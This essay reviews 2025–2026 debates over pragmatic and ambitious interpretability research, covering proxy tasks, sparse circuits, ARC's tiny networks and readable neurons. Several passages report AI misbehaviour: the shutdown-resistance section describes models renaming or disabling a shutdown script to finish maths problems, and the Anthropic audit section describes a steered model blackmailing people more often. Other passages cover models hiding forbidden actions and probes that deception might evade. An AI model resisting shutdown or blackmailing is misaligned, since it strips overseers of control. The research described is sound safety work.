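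The team's preference for quick feedback doesn't depend on these dates. The team thinks long-term progress usually breaks down into shorter steps, and that people get further when they can tell whether each step worked. Its main evidence is its own work on sparse autoencoders in 2024, when it chose the wrong measurements. This is fairly weak evidence for a general claim about research, because it is one team's account of one year.

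The team also believes that partial understanding is enough. In its view, a network has some readable structure that explains the main factors in its behaviour, plus a long tail of messy rules of thumb that also affect performance. Interpretability's successes have come from the readable part, and researchers have made little progress on the rest. For example, larger autoencoders keep finding new concepts in the error left by smaller ones. Networks can also compensate when researchers disable a component, which makes such experiments hard to interpret. The team grants that more time and investment might overcome these obstacles.

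Much of the advice would survive a far later date for AGI.

| Advice | If AGI were 20 years away |
|---|---|
| Test findings on an objective task | Still applies, because researchers can fool themselves on any schedule |
| Try the simplest method first | Still applies, because it saves effort |
| Check progress after about two weeks | Still applies, though the right interval depends on how long experiments take |
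| Study today's most capable models | Weaker, because later systems may work differently |
| Leave complete reverse-engineering to a minority | Weaker, because it would have longer to succeed |
| Favour work that pays off in two to five years | Mostly lapses |

Someone who expects AGI in 2050 could therefore accept the first three rows and still spend a career on complete reverse-engineering. Google DeepMind doesn't object to this and only wants people who do reverse-engineering to show results on tasks too.

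### The procedure

A project normally starts with an account of how it could help AGI go well. The researchers use this to choose a "North Star", a stepping-stone goal such as stopping future models from behaving differently during tests. They can't experiment on future models, so they also need a proxy task. For this goal, they might take a current model that behaves differently during tests and try to suppress the difference. A proxy task is good enough if success would convince them that they had moved closer to the North Star.

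These researchers then start with the simplest methods, such as prompting the model, reading its written reasoning, steering it or training a probe. They develop something more complicated only if those fail. Simple methods are quick to test, and each layer of complexity adds settings to tune and places for bugs, which makes engineers less likely to use the result.

For other projects, which begin with curiosity, the team recommends starting with something likely to matter in future systems, such as real misbehaviour by a deployed model. It is wary of tiny networks because their quirks may not carry over. The researchers explore freely for a fixed period, ideally about two weeks, and stop every few days to ask what they have found. At the end they look for a task that tests their insight. If they can't find one, they should move on, though they may extend the period once first.

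Constantin Venhoff and Ivan Arcuschin, whom the team supervised, worked roughly this way. They compared a model before and after training in step-by-step reasoning. The two versions differed mostly at the start of certain sentences, such as those beginning with "Wait", where the model goes back over its work. The earlier version could backtrack fairly well once "Wait" was in the text, so they guessed that it mainly lacked the ability to identify when to backtrack. To test this, they had the earlier version write the answers and used the later one only to signal when to backtrack. The combination recovered a substantial part of the later version's performance. They devised the test after forming the hypothesis, which the team's rules allow.

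### The shutdown-resistance study

In 2025 Palisade Research, a group that tests AI systems for dangerous behaviour, reported that some models sabotaged a shutdown mechanism to finish a task. OpenAI's o3 did so often, and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro less often. The sabotage might have been an early sign of a survival drive. Google DeepMind's interpretability team used Palisade's scenario as a proxy task for working out, in future models, whether behaviour that looks misaligned really is or has an innocent explanation.

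Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity* describes the team's version of the scenario. The model solves maths problems and runs a command to get each new one. The third time, it also gets a warning that the next request will shut down its machine. It hasn't submitted its answers yet, so it can't finish if it obeys. The team ran each variant 1,000 times with Gemini 2.5 Pro.

| Version of the scenario | Runs in which Gemini complied |
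|---|---|
| No advance instruction about shutdown | 7% |
| Instruction to allow a shutdown if a warning appears | 84% |
| Instruction that shutdown takes priority over everything else | 100% |
| The same, plus a statement that a newer model will replace this one | 100% |
| Shutdown requested only after the model has submitted its answers | 100% |

The 7% figure makes Gemini look more defiant than it was. The team counted any response other than immediately requesting the next problem as a failure, even trying to save its answers first. But in some failures in the second version, Gemini tried to rename the shutdown script or make it impossible to run.

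The researchers first read what Gemini wrote just after the warning. Whenever it failed to comply in the second version, it wrote that it had to find a way to finish the maths, or at least keep its progress. In 89% of those failures, it also raised the possibility that the shutdown message was part of the real challenge. The researchers inferred that Gemini had two conflicting instructions with no clear priority between them. If so, either ranking the instructions or removing the conflict should end the resistance, and both did. The clearer wording also ended resistance in all 500 runs of each of the OpenAI models o3 and o4-mini.

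The team did not examine Gemini 2.5 Pro's activations, because methods that look inside the model took a lot of resources to apply and simple methods had already answered the question.

With no failures in 1,000 runs, the true failure rate for that exact wording is probably below about 0.3%. But the new wording also told Gemini to keep requesting problems, because it had sometimes stopped without running any command, misinterpreting this as the way to accept a shutdown. Some of the improvement must have come from that added instruction. This doesn't weaken the researchers' conclusion, since stopping early was also an innocent misunderstanding.

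The explanation has held up better than the fix. In *Shutdown Resistance in Reasoning Models*, Palisade tried an instruction that gave shutdown priority over "literally any other instruction", and found that clearer wording reduced resistance without ending it. Google DeepMind's researchers ran Palisade's clarified prompts and confirmed that these worked less well than their own. According to Google DeepMind, Palisade later found that some of OpenAI's Codex models, which specialise in programming, occasionally resisted even with the successful wording. The Google DeepMind team couldn't investigate because those models are closed.

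Palisade's later paper, *Incomplete Tasks Induce Shutdown Resistance in Some Frontier LLMs*, covers more than 100,000 trials on thirteen models. It too found that small changes in the instructions had large effects. The system prompt holds a developer's standing instructions, yet models obeyed an instruction to allow shutdown less often when it appeared there than when it came from the user.

One reader thought Google DeepMind's team had drawn the wrong lesson. Avoiding shutdown helps with almost any goal, so a capable model may infer this without being told. The reader thought Gemini had done so, and that the clearer prompt only showed that it currently prioritizes following instructions over avoiding shutdown. Developers can't write a prompt for every harmful shortcut a model might find. One of the researchers replied that Gemini had a particular task and could infer that a shutdown would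 interrupt that task, which is enough to explain the results without a general tendency towards self-preservation.

The two agree on nearly everything Gemini did. They disagree about what its behavior predicts for later models with longer tasks, and more runs of the same scenario wouldn't settle that disagreement. The study is good evidence that this scenario can't reveal a survival drive, and Google DeepMind accepts that the study doesn't rule one out.

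### What the team concedes

The team agrees that undirected research may produce the most important breakthroughs and that some of the field should pursue it, but its members disagree about how much. They expect curiosity-driven work to attract too many people because researchers enjoy it, so they think the next researcher choosing a project should probably move towards measurable tasks.

This depends on what other researchers are doing. The team has the impression that most people in the field favour curiosity-driven science, but finds it hard to say how many work on complete reverse-engineering. Richard Ngo and David Bau, among others, also doubt that good science comes from planning backward from an intended impact.

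### Objections to proxy tasks

Any measure tends to become less reliable once people optimize for it, a problem known as Goodhart's law. Google DeepMind gives the example of a lie detector that catches a model only when it writes something like "I should lie now". Such a detector could get a perfect score on a benchmark and still miss a model that lies strategically. The team recommends continually looking for ways a method could do well on the task without achieving the real goal, testing on different data, and replacing the task if necessary.

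*Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) sets a stricter standard, under which success on a proxy task supports a broader conclusion only if the task rules out other explanations that would produce the same success but fail on the real goal. The auditing game, in which teams searched for a model's hidden objective, shows how hard this is. Google DeepMind's team admires the game but notes that some solutions amounted to a sophisticated text search of the training data. Careful researchers can exclude some alternative explanations, but not those that depend on abilities no current model has. This limits how much any proxy task can show about much more capable systems.

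For the same reason, people who accept proxy tasks disagree about which to use. One reader of the team's post preferred using models that researchers have deliberately trained to have a dangerous property. For example, researchers can sometimes extract a secret from a model by writing the first words of its answer, but a smarter model might notice the trick. They could train a current model to know about the trick and see whether it still works. Nanda's team is happy to use such models to test one specific thing, but doubts that people will learn much by exploring them freely.

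A two-week check could also lead researchers to abandon a slow project just before it succeeds. The team replies that researchers can continue after a check if they see progress or still have ideas, or they can try another approach to the same problem. Some research, such as designing new kinds of network, needs longer intervals.

Whether early checks do harm depends on when good ideas start to show promise. Suppose one idea in ten is good, and a good idea has a 20% chance of showing promise in any two-week period. A new idea then has a 2% chance of showing promise in its first two weeks. After a month without any, the chance that an idea is good has fallen to 6.6%, and its chance of showing promise in the next two weeks to 1.3%, so a researcher with new ideas to try should switch to one of them. These numbers are invented, but the reasoning holds whenever a good idea is as likely to show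 promise early as late. It fails for ideas that need months of groundwork, because a month without promising results is no evidence against them. Strict two-week checks would eliminate all such ideas, which may include the ones that basic research is best at producing.

The third objection concerns what researchers compare their methods with. Yogesh, in *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap*, describes two scoreboards, one for learning how a model works and one for improving a safety measurement. Researchers who use a model's internals have to do extra work, yet on the second scoreboard they compete with people who simply prompt the model. The projects that survive are the ones that beat simpler methods, and these may not be the ones that taught researchers anything.

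Yogesh's example is the activation-to-text tool that Fraser-Taliente and colleagues built. They acknowledge that nobody can tell which part of an activation led to a given explanation, and that the tool may describe thoughts that aren't there. Yogesh concludes that it fails as an account of the model and may fail as a safety monitor. The second conclusion seems too harsh. According to *AI Safety at the Frontier Paper Highlights of May and June*, the tool revealed that Claude Opus 4.6 suspected it was being tested, though it hadn't written this in its output. An investigator can treat such a finding as a lead and check it by other means.

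Google DeepMind's framework partly addresses the main complaint, because a proxy task can measure understanding. For example, a researcher who claims to know why a model deceives people can test that claim by predicting which small change to the prompt will stop the deception. The team considers comparison with rival methods less important for such projects. But it thinks most useful contributions to safety so far have been methods, and it calls such comparisons crucial for those. Yogesh's worry therefore applies to much of the work the team most wants to see. A method that loses to prompting today might lead to one that wins on later models, but today's comparison would count against it.

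### Exploring first and measuring later

Jack Lindsey's team at Anthropic, which had five people at the time, carried out the Sonnet 4.5 audit that Nanda likes to cite. Lindsey's approach relies less on tasks. The team starts with an interesting question or behaviour and tries whatever occurs to them until they understand it. Lindsey finds an objective task useful as a final check but not much help along the way, and is wary of concentrating on one too early.

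The audit began when the researchers steered the model towards thinking it was in real use, to see what would happen. The model blackmailed people more often. Increasing blackmail would not have been a sensible target, because a method tuned to produce it would reveal nothing about how the model behaves when it thinks nobody is testing it. Suppressing the model's remarks about being in a test was a legitimate target, but too easy to meet. Several steering vectors suppressed the remarks completely without changing the rate of blackmail, and the team had to explore further to understand why.

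Another project, led by Christina Lu, set out to understand the "Assistant", the character that a chatbot plays. The researchers spent a month or two without a clear goal before they noticed that the direction along which the model's activations varied most seemed to measure how much it was acting as the Assistant. They then had a specific task, which was to hold the model at the Assistant end and see whether it became harder to manipulate. *AI Safety at the Frontier Paper Highlights of January 2026* (2026) appears to report the outcome, which is that models drift along this direction in emotionally charged conversations and that the drift is associated with more harmful responses.

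A strict two-week limit might well have ended that project. Google DeepMind agrees that choosing a task at the start might have failed, but thinks Lindsey's team can work under looser rules than most because its members are among the first to look inside each new Anthropic model, which makes them likely to find something new, and because they have unusually good judgment about what to pursue. Both explanations are plausible, but they can't be checked against the team's failures because nobody has published a list of them.

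### The year since

Google DeepMind's probes for Gemini, described in January 2026, are the clearest practical success close to this approach. But by the team's own definition, a monitor for present-day misuse is applied interpretability, because the task is the goal itself, not a proxy for a later one. The team has also continued to criticise new tools. In March, Jakkli, Rajamanoharan and Nanda published "Current activation oracles are hard to use", a post about models that answer questions about another model's activations. *Retrieval is Enough* (2026) cites the post.

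Other researchers have reached a similar position with less emphasis on AGI. In *Interpretability Can Be Actionable*, Orgad, Barez and colleagues (2026) argue that the field lacks a standard for judging its work more than it lacks new methods. They would judge a finding by whether it lets people outside interpretability make a concrete decision or change something, and whether anyone has validated it. They say they don't want to downplay exploratory research. By November, the survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) listed pragmatic interpretability as one of six main orientations in the field.

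Researchers also still disagree about what networks are like inside. Cammarata argued in October that most neurons are readable, and Nanda disagreed, according to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher Who Helped Prove AI* (2026). If Cammarata is right, complete reverse-engineering is more promising and one of the pragmatic team's premises is weaker. Researchers would still have the same reason to test their findings on tasks, because they can misread a clean network too.

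The largest change came on 3 December 2026, when Lindsey announced that Anthropic's interpretability team had moved away from its long-term programme of fully understanding networks. The team now concentrates on research likely to help safety work immediately or within 6 to 18 months, compared with Google DeepMind's ten-year horizon. It still does some basic science on how models think and how they generalise from their training.

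Lindsey's reasons include problems that already exist. Models have attacked real computer systems and tried to hide forbidden actions, and investigators need to know what they were "thinking" at the time. Reading a model's written reasoning may also become less informative. OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor than that of the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. The shutdown study worked because Gemini wrote down why it was stalling. If newer models do more of their thinking without writing it down, reading their reasoning, which is the easiest method, will fail more often, and methods that use activations will win more of the comparisons that Yogesh considers unfair.

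A year before Anthropic's move, Nanda's team advised the next researcher to choose measurable tasks because too few people were doing so. Now that two of the leading teams have made that choice, the next researcher has less reason, by the same reasoning, to do so too.

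## Why do others still pursue open-ended understanding?

By December 2026, two of the leading interpretability teams had put near-term safety work first. People who still defend open-ended research have different reasons. Leo Gao of OpenAI thinks that fully understanding neural networks would improve safety more than partial tools can. Richard Ngo, an AI researcher, thinks people rarely make great discoveries by working backwards from the impact they want. David Bau, who runs an interpretability lab, thinks researchers should ask what thinking is even if nobody finds a use for the answer.

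If the understanding arrives after the dangerous systems do, Gao's case is much weaker, but Bau's is nearly as strong. Gao's case also depends much more than Bau's on whether people can fully understand a network at all.

### Gao's case

In *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*, Gao argues, speaking personally and not for OpenAI, that you often can't tell what a model is doing from its behaviour alone. *Same behavior, different mechanism* (2026) supports this with a small experiment on 30 small networks that read a string of ones and zeros and track whether the number of ones so far is odd or even. All 30 get every answer right, so their accuracy can't distinguish them. But the smallest set of internal units that met the study's threshold for carrying the task had two units in ten of the networks, three in nineteen and four in one.

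Gao also expects AGI to look very different from today's models, so knowledge that applies only to today's models will not last. Someone who understands why a safety method works has a better chance of noticing when it is about to stop working. Gao compares working without that understanding to fixing broken software by changing settings until it runs.

The 30 networks complicate this part of the argument, because if networks trained on the same simple task end up with different circuits, a complete account of one may not describe the next. Any knowledge that carries over would have to be more general, such as what kinds of circuit networks tend to learn. Gao hopes for this, and thinks small models may contain recurring patterns that would make larger ones quicker to understand.

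Gao agrees with Google DeepMind's team that researchers need feedback, but thinks ambitious interpretability already has good measures of progress. One measure tests an explanation of a feature. Researchers describe when the feature is active, use the description to predict its activations, replace the real values with the predictions, and check whether the model still performs as well. Another, causal scrubbing, tests an explanation of a circuit. Researchers replace activations with those from other inputs wherever the explanation implies that this shouldn't matter, and check whether the behaviour stays the same.

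Every existing technique scores zero on the strictest measures that Gao's field can devise, so those measures can't help anyone choose between two methods. Researchers therefore use weaker tests and tighten them over time. Gao admits that this creates a bad incentive, because a circuit that passes a harder test may look no more impressive than an older one that passed an easier test.

Both sides therefore accept that researchers need to measure their progress. Gao would judge it by tests like these, and Google DeepMind by results on tasks.

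### Circuits with half a dozen parts

Gao's main evidence of progress is a comparison between two circuits. In 2022, researchers explained how a language model completes sentences such as "When Anna and Tom went to the shop, Tom gave a drink to" with the name "Anna". Their circuit contained more than two dozen attention heads, the parts of a model that move information between words. Each head has 64 channels, so the circuit had over 1,500 channels, and the researchers did not try to explain the neurons.

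Gao's group instead trained new models with most of their connections missing. In these sparse models, about half a dozen channels and neurons are enough to explain a behaviour of roughly similar complexity. A person can often understand the whole circuit in a day.

The group also used a somewhat stricter test. To check that nothing outside a circuit matters, researchers replace the activations of all the other parts of the model with their averages. The averages in 2022 came from sentences of the same type as the task, so they could still carry useful information, such as the fact that the sentence contains two names and should end with one of them. The newer averages come from the full range of the model's training data, which removes most of that information.

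The comparison isn't fair, though, because the 2022 researchers explained a model that already existed, while Gao's group built models to be easy to explain. A network with few connections is likely to have small circuits, so the result is little evidence of how simple the circuits in an ordinary network are. Gao acknowledges the problem and guesses that the technique will extend to existing models. But the comparison also understates the improvement, because the older circuit left out neurons and would have been even larger with them.

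Even in the sparse models, randomly chosen neurons and connections are much harder to interpret than those in the circuits the group isolated, so explaining one behaviour falls far short of explaining the whole model.

Gao doesn't expect this method to scale to the most capable models, but hopes to produce a fully interpretable version of GPT-1, OpenAI's language model from 2018, and to learn enough from it to do the same for GPT-2. Researchers might also connect a sparse model to an existing one to explain a narrow part of what the existing model does. GPT-1 is a very early starting point for someone who expects AGI in five years, but the plan could still work in time if interpreting each model made the next one much easier to interpret.

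### Can anyone hold all the detail?

One commenter on Gao's post asked what "full understanding" would mean. The commenter thought it unattainable if it means that a person can answer any question about a model, because models absorb much of the world's detail and nobody can hold it all in mind. Looking up only the relevant details for each question would not solve this, because to be certain of an answer, the person would have to show that nothing elsewhere in the model could overturn it, which means considering all the detail again.

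The remaining option is to accept answers that are well supported but not certain. The commenter had become less hopeful about this too, because other parts of a network compensate when researchers disable one, and some attention heads counteract the answer that others produce. This modest goal also sounds a lot like pragmatic interpretability. The commenter still liked most of the ambitious projects and thought many of them were more likely to apply to very different future systems.

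Another commenter defended ambitious work by pointing out a limit of pragmatic work. Suppose developers have a probe that detects deception, and they keep changing the model until the probe no longer detects any. They may end up with an honest model, or with one whose deception the probe can't detect. Someone who understands the mechanism can find out what went wrong and fix the cause. The commenter added that people should call an agenda promising if it "could lead somewhere given 10 years of effort, plus maybe lots of AI labour".

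Ten years from that exchange is the end of 2035. Erdil's median date for full automation is 2040, which would leave enough time even without much help from AI. Patel's forecast of 2030 would leave too little, and the case for ambitious work would then depend almost entirely on AI labour.

### Networks with a few hundred weights

In January 2026, the Alignment Research Center (ARC), which works on the theory of alignment, responded to the dispute by publishing some very small networks that it could not explain. The models in ARC's *AlgZoo* have between 8 and 1,408 parameters, while commercial language models have billions. The networks that ARC had studied the longest read a list of numbers and report the position of the second largest.

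| Parameters | Numbers in the list | Accuracy | How well ARC understood it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2 | About 99.99% | Fully |
| 32 | 3 | 98.5% | More or less fully |
| 432 | 10 | 95.3% | Partly |

ARC has an unusually precise definition of an explanation. Researchers must estimate a network's accuracy by reasoning from its weights, without running it on examples. They then compare this estimate with one made by running the network on random examples, using the same amount of compute. If the estimate from the weights is worse, the explanation hasn't captured enough of how the network works.

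When given two numbers, the network only has to identify the smaller one. The possible inputs divide into a few regions, and in each region a different straight-line formula gives the network's output. ARC found where in each region the network would be wrong and calculated an error rate of about 1 in 13,000, which was very close to the measured rate. Estimating the rate that precisely from examples would have taken tens of thousands of them.

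To decide whether this was full understanding, ARC counted how many coincidences the explanation took for granted, measured in bits. A fact with even odds, such as whether a weight is positive, counts as one bit. The explanation used 14 such facts about the weights and 4 comparisons between coefficients. It also relied on two pairs of coefficients being equal to within one part in 2¹¹, which adds 11 bits for each pair:

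14 + 4 + 2 × 11 = 40 bits

ARC considers a network fully understood if this total is no larger than the amount of selection that training applied to the weights. A longer explanation would contain coincidences that training can't account for. ARC thought a total of 40 bits plausibly met this standard.

Checking every region is infeasible for the 432-parameter network, because the number of regions grows exponentially as the network takes more steps. ARC looked for meaningful neurons instead and worked out roughly what 5 of the 16 do. Some of these neurons track the largest number so far, leaving out one of the numbers. Leaving out a number changes the maximum only if that number was the largest, and the new maximum is then the second largest. ARC used this idea to build a 22-neuron network by hand that is 99% accurate.

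But most of the other 11 neurons have many strong connections, and ARC could not match them to the parts of its handmade network. It also had no way to track the errors in its approximations. Readers who tried the problem described more of the mechanism. ARC asked one of them whether the description could be used to estimate accuracy from the weights, the step where its own attempt had stopped.

*Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (2026) makes progress on a related problem, showing that reasoning from the weights can be more efficient than sampling random inputs for some large networks. However, these networks are untrained. A method can treat their random weights statistically, but in a trained network it would have to find the particular structure that training produced.

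ARC thinks that fully understanding its networks is practically a prerequisite for fully understanding language models, since language models can easily do the same tasks. This argument is persuasive if "fully" means what ARC means by it. By a weaker standard, small networks may not be the easiest to understand, because a network with only 16 neurons may need to use each one for several purposes. Gao's circuits would probably also fail ARC's test, but a person can still follow them easily. ARC's result is strong evidence against our being able to guarantee everything a model might do, but much weaker evidence against our being able to explain particular behaviours.

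### Reading individual neurons

The most encouraging evidence from 2026 comes from ordinary, unsimplified networks. Cammarata claims that most neurons have one main function. If this is correct, it removes the main reason researchers had for translating a network into another form before studying it.

Cammarata trained versions of an image network across a 300-fold range of sizes. The smaller versions used broader categories, such as one neuron for all cars where a larger network had neurons for particular kinds. If superposition explained confusing neurons, the smaller versions should have packed more unrelated things together. Many neurons that seem to respond to unrelated things may also have developed those responses step by step. One neuron in a language model first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and finally the phrase "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy".

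*Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), which Cammarata co-authored, tested the idea on Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, an open-weights language model. AI agents wrote a short description of what each neuron does, and another model used the descriptions to predict whether a neuron would fire in a passage. Its predictions were 95% accurate, but the test was fairly easy because the passages where the neuron didn't fire were random text.

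In a harder test, similar to one of Gao's measures, the researchers switched off a neuron, then replaced its activity with values that a model had predicted from the description alone. For strong activations, this undid 73% of the repairable damage. The result falls well short of Gao's measure, which would require replacing features throughout the model in this way without making it perform worse. It is still much better than the result for the one-layer model that Anthropic studied in 2023, where the median neuron scored 0 out of 14 for interpretability.

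Tigges and colleagues also reported that few neurons matter at any one time. When they switched off the 92.2% of neurons with the weakest activity for each token (a word or part of a word), the model's prediction error rose by only 2.9%.

In reply, *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) ran a similar test on 23 open models. It measured how many neurons each model had to keep for its error to rise by no more than 2.9%. Larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons but more neurons in total.

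| Model family | Sizes tested (parameters) | Neurons needed per token | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270 million to 27 billion | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5 times |
| Qwen3 | 0.6 to 14 billion | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1 times |
| OLMo | 1 to 7 billion | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3 times |
| Granite | 2 to 8 billion | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4 times |

The original figure of 7.8% also seems to somewhat understate the share of active neurons the model needs. Qwen3.6-35B-A3B sends each token through a few specialised groups of neurons and one group shared by all tokens, which Tigges and colleagues left alone. With the shared group included, their rule keeps about 18% of the active neurons. If all the active neurons are chosen by the same standard, the model needs 12%.

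None of this refutes Cammarata, because the number of neurons in use is separate from the number of functions each one has. inneratom-ai plans to test the 90% claim next. Both could be right, in which case a person could read any neuron but not all of the relevant ones. At one description a second, reading about 286,000 neurons would take more than three days without a break and cover only one token. This is consistent with the commenter's doubt that anyone could hold all the detail.

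Readable neurons might also leave part of the network unexplained. In *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, Linsefors (2026) agrees that neurons probably don't pack unrelated features together, but expects some of this packing in the residual stream, the shared set of numbers that each layer reads from and adds to. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, testingthewaters (2026) points out that nobody outside the AI companies knows whether these methods work on the companies' private designs, though at least some of the work probably carries over.

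The work at Anthropic is more reassuring about how the parts fit together. Shone and Dunlap found that a neuron's output means roughly the same thing across most layers, so researchers may not need a new dictionary for each one. A model usually spreads a fact over many neurons, but those neurons generally represent concepts related to the fact. One neuron promotes the word "John" in text about both the author of the fourth Gospel and the password-cracking program John the Ripper. Someone who looked only at the texts that activate it might think it had two unrelated functions, but it has the same effect on the output in both cases.

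Shone and Dunlap then tried the neurons on safety tasks in open models. Neurons picked for their apparent meaning steered behaviour about as well as methods that need training. They detected harmful text better than a keyword search, but usually less well than a classifier trained on labelled examples, so they would be most useful where such examples are scarce, as with deception. Neurons also helped an auditor find hidden behaviours. Other experiments with them suggested that most of the unlearning methods tested hide dangerous knowledge instead of removing it.

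All this makes Gao's programme look more feasible than it did in December 2025. Researchers may be able to find small circuits in ordinary models without first training special models, and Arora and colleagues have built a method for tracing circuits through ordinary neurons. But Lindsey announced the Anthropic team's move to nearer-term work only ten days after the company published Shone and Dunlap's results, so better prospects for full understanding evidently didn't outweigh the team's reasons for moving.

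### Newton, Darwin and a ten-year limit

Ngo objects to how Google DeepMind's team chooses its research. In a comment on the team's announcement, Ngo argued that thinking about impact, comparative advantage and payoffs within ten years steers people away from important science, and that nobody could have described beforehand how the greatest breakthroughs would have their impact. Ngo asks readers to imagine Newton or Darwin trying to predict how their theories would change the world before inventing them, and considering only plans that would work within ten years.

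Darwin wouldn't have met such a limit, since he began his first notebook on how species change in 1837 and didn't publish *On the Origin of Species* until 1859. If a funder had imposed the limit for no good reason, the world would have lost a great theory. But if something had been going to make the theory useless in 1847, dropping the limit would not have made Darwin finish sooner. Google DeepMind's team chose its limit partly because it thinks AGI may arrive within that time. Ngo's argument shows what the team gives up by planning this way, but not that unplanned research would produce results in time.

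Ngo also thinks the limit itself does harm by creating a feeling of scarcity and tension in which people do worse science. This could be true even if the deadline is real. It is a claim about how researchers think, and the examples of Newton and Darwin are not direct evidence for it.

Arguing from famous scientists has a more basic problem, which is survivorship bias. We remember Newton and Darwin because they succeeded, and we don't remember the curious people whose questions led nowhere. Suppose that nine of the ten greatest discoveries came from curiosity and one from a practical plan. If 9,000 people followed their curiosity and 500 followed a plan, the curious made one great discovery per 1,000 people and the planners one per 500. A researcher choosing between the two approaches needs these rates, which a list of great discoveries doesn't provide.

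The medical evidence doesn't provide them either, because the 101 promising findings all came from papers that already claimed a medical use. But it partly supports Ngo. Few of those findings reached patients, which suggests that scientists are poor judges of their own work's impact, even when they write for leading journals.

In the same comment, Ngo criticised much of AI safety as "marginalist", meaning it aims for small improvements and has given up on solving the main problem. Rohin Shah, who works on AI safety at Google DeepMind, replied that the great majority of progress in the world comes from marginalist approaches. Many people sincerely believe these approaches can greatly reduce the risk from AI, and anyone who agrees should generally prefer them.

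Ngo then withdrew the word and instead distinguished scientific work from engineering. Scientific work might reveal something fundamental about intelligence, and if it succeeded, people would know in advance that a system was safe. Ngo thought ambitious interpretability had been aiming for this, while pragmatic interpretability was engineering and might drift into producing evidence to persuade politicians and company leaders. Shah replied that "engineering" in this sense includes much of what most people call science, and restated the original claim using the new word.

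After clearing up several misunderstandings, Ngo and Shah still disagree about the combined effect of a large amount of engineering work. Shah expects it to reduce the risk of catastrophe substantially, but accepts that any particular project might make things worse. Ngo puts the chance of catastrophe below 50% and doesn't believe that everyone will die unless researchers understand intelligence from first principles, but thinks engineering work helps only with luck and can easily do harm. In Ngo's view, people must at least attempt something principled for their work to be reliably good, and mechanistic interpretability is one of roughly two areas of AI safety that meet this standard.

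Shah found this hard to reconcile with Ngo's fairly moderate estimate of the danger, because if the outcome is still in doubt, many kinds of effort should be able to improve the odds. Ngo's position could make sense if people were nearly incapable of telling improvements from mistakes, but Shah considered that an unusual view. At the end of the exchange, Shah was still unsure exactly what Ngo believed. They disagree about whether engineering can be trusted to help at all, so a later or earlier date for AGI wouldn't settle the disagreement.

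Another commenter argued, against both Ngo and Bau, that curiosity also drove most of the AI progress that safety researchers now worry about. Ngo replied that the early researchers had wanted to understand thinking, and that the field set that goal aside when it began to chase better scores with larger networks. Ngo admitted that such a story is easy to construct after the fact.

### Bau and the telescope

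*In Defense of Curiosity* (Bau, 2025) responds to Google DeepMind's team with a story about glass. In 1600 the glassmakers of Murano, near Venice, were making lenses for spectacles that let people with failing sight keep working. Bau calls this pragmatic glassmaking and is grateful for it. In 1608 a Dutch spectacle-maker applied for a patent on a tube of lenses that made distant things look close. Galileo heard about it the next year, built his own, and increased the magnification from three times to twenty. He showed the Venetian senators ships that were still hours from port, and they doubled his salary.

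Galileo then pointed the telescope at the sky instead of at ships and saw moons going round Jupiter, which was direct evidence that not everything circles the Earth. Bau thinks AI has put researchers in a similar position, because people used to have only one example of rational thought, their own, and now have a second that they can take apart and inspect neuron by neuron. Bau wants them to ask what thinking, belief and meaning are, even without a practical reason.

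One reader objected that Galileo wasn't idly curious, since he had wrestled with the great scientific questions of his time and hoped the telescope would help answer them. Bau agreed, rewrote a paragraph to say so, and added that some questions are more important than others. This brings Bau closer to Google DeepMind's team, which also tells curious researchers to start where they are likely to find something important. They still disagree about whether researchers must eventually validate the finding on a task.

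The story also depends more on practical work than Bau's conclusion suggests. Spectacle-makers had already developed the lenses, and the telescope had an obvious military use before Galileo turned it on Jupiter. Once he had it, pointing it at the sky took little extra effort. Interpretability researchers who build a tool for auditing models could likewise use it on a basic question for a few days without giving up much safety work. Galileo's example does less to justify a ten-year programme with no practical aim, which is a much larger commitment.

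As a defence of knowledge for its own sake, though, Bau's argument doesn't depend on the research finishing before transformative AI arrives. An account of how a network represents meaning would still be true afterwards, and people would probably still want to know it.

Bau considers the question of what thinking is a less important reason to do interpretability than helping people keep understanding the world as AI takes over more of the thinking. Researchers could, for example, teach people things that AI systems have learned and no human has known. Bau says too few people work on this kind of help. Unlike the question of what thinking is, it becomes more urgent as timelines shorten, because people may stop thinking for themselves before anyone has found a way to help them keep up.

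## Could AI systems finish research that people leave incomplete?

Slow research might still produce useful results under short AI timelines if AI systems did most of the remaining work. Vladimir Nesov argued this in April 2025 in *Short Timelines Don't Devalue Long Horizon Research*. He expects that once AI can do research, people will have to tell it what to work on, and that they can do this well only for lines of research they already partly understand. Even a hopelessly incomplete agenda could help them direct AI researchers, and without one they would have to rely more on the AI's own judgement. Nesov therefore thinks it reasonable to start work that would take people decades to finish, even if long timelines are unlikely.

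Nesov was thinking mainly of theory, such as agent foundations, which studies what it means to have goals and make decisions, and thought that interpretability more plausibly had short-term uses. That is true of probes and steering vectors, which engineers already use, but less true of ambitious interpretability. ARC's researchers could only partly explain a network with 432 parameters, and few people would expect human researchers to fully explain a commercial model by 2030. If Nesov's argument works for theory, it should also work for ambitious interpretability, provided that partial progress helps people direct an AI.

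Partial progress would help AI systems much more if it showed what counts as success than if it only added experimental results. Experiments on networks are quick, so AI agents could repeat many of them in days, and a half-finished catalogue of neurons would save them little time. AI agents wrote the neuron descriptions that Tigges and colleagues tested, for example. Criteria for success are harder to replace. ARC has a precise definition of an explanation, and Google DeepMind's team found that a low reconstruction error doesn't make an autoencoder useful. People took much longer to work out each of these than the minute an AI researcher would need to read it.

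### Who would pick up the work?

Nikola Jurkovic replied to Nesov that an unfinished agenda is worth little unless AI agents actually pursue it. An AI company's leadership will decide whether they do, or will leave the decision to AI agents it trusts. Jurkovic concluded that researchers with long-term projects should focus on making their work credible and getting wide agreement about how it would help. Jurkovic also advised them to get into a position to supervise AI agents, and to put off projects that need a lot of engineering until engineering takes little effort. Jurkovic noted that some of this advice conflicts, because engineering-heavy results may be especially good at establishing credibility.

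John Wentworth doubted that company leaders would matter much. No company had a lasting lead, and the public could use models close to the best ones, so outside researchers could use them for whatever they liked. Wentworth advised learning how to use AI researchers productively.

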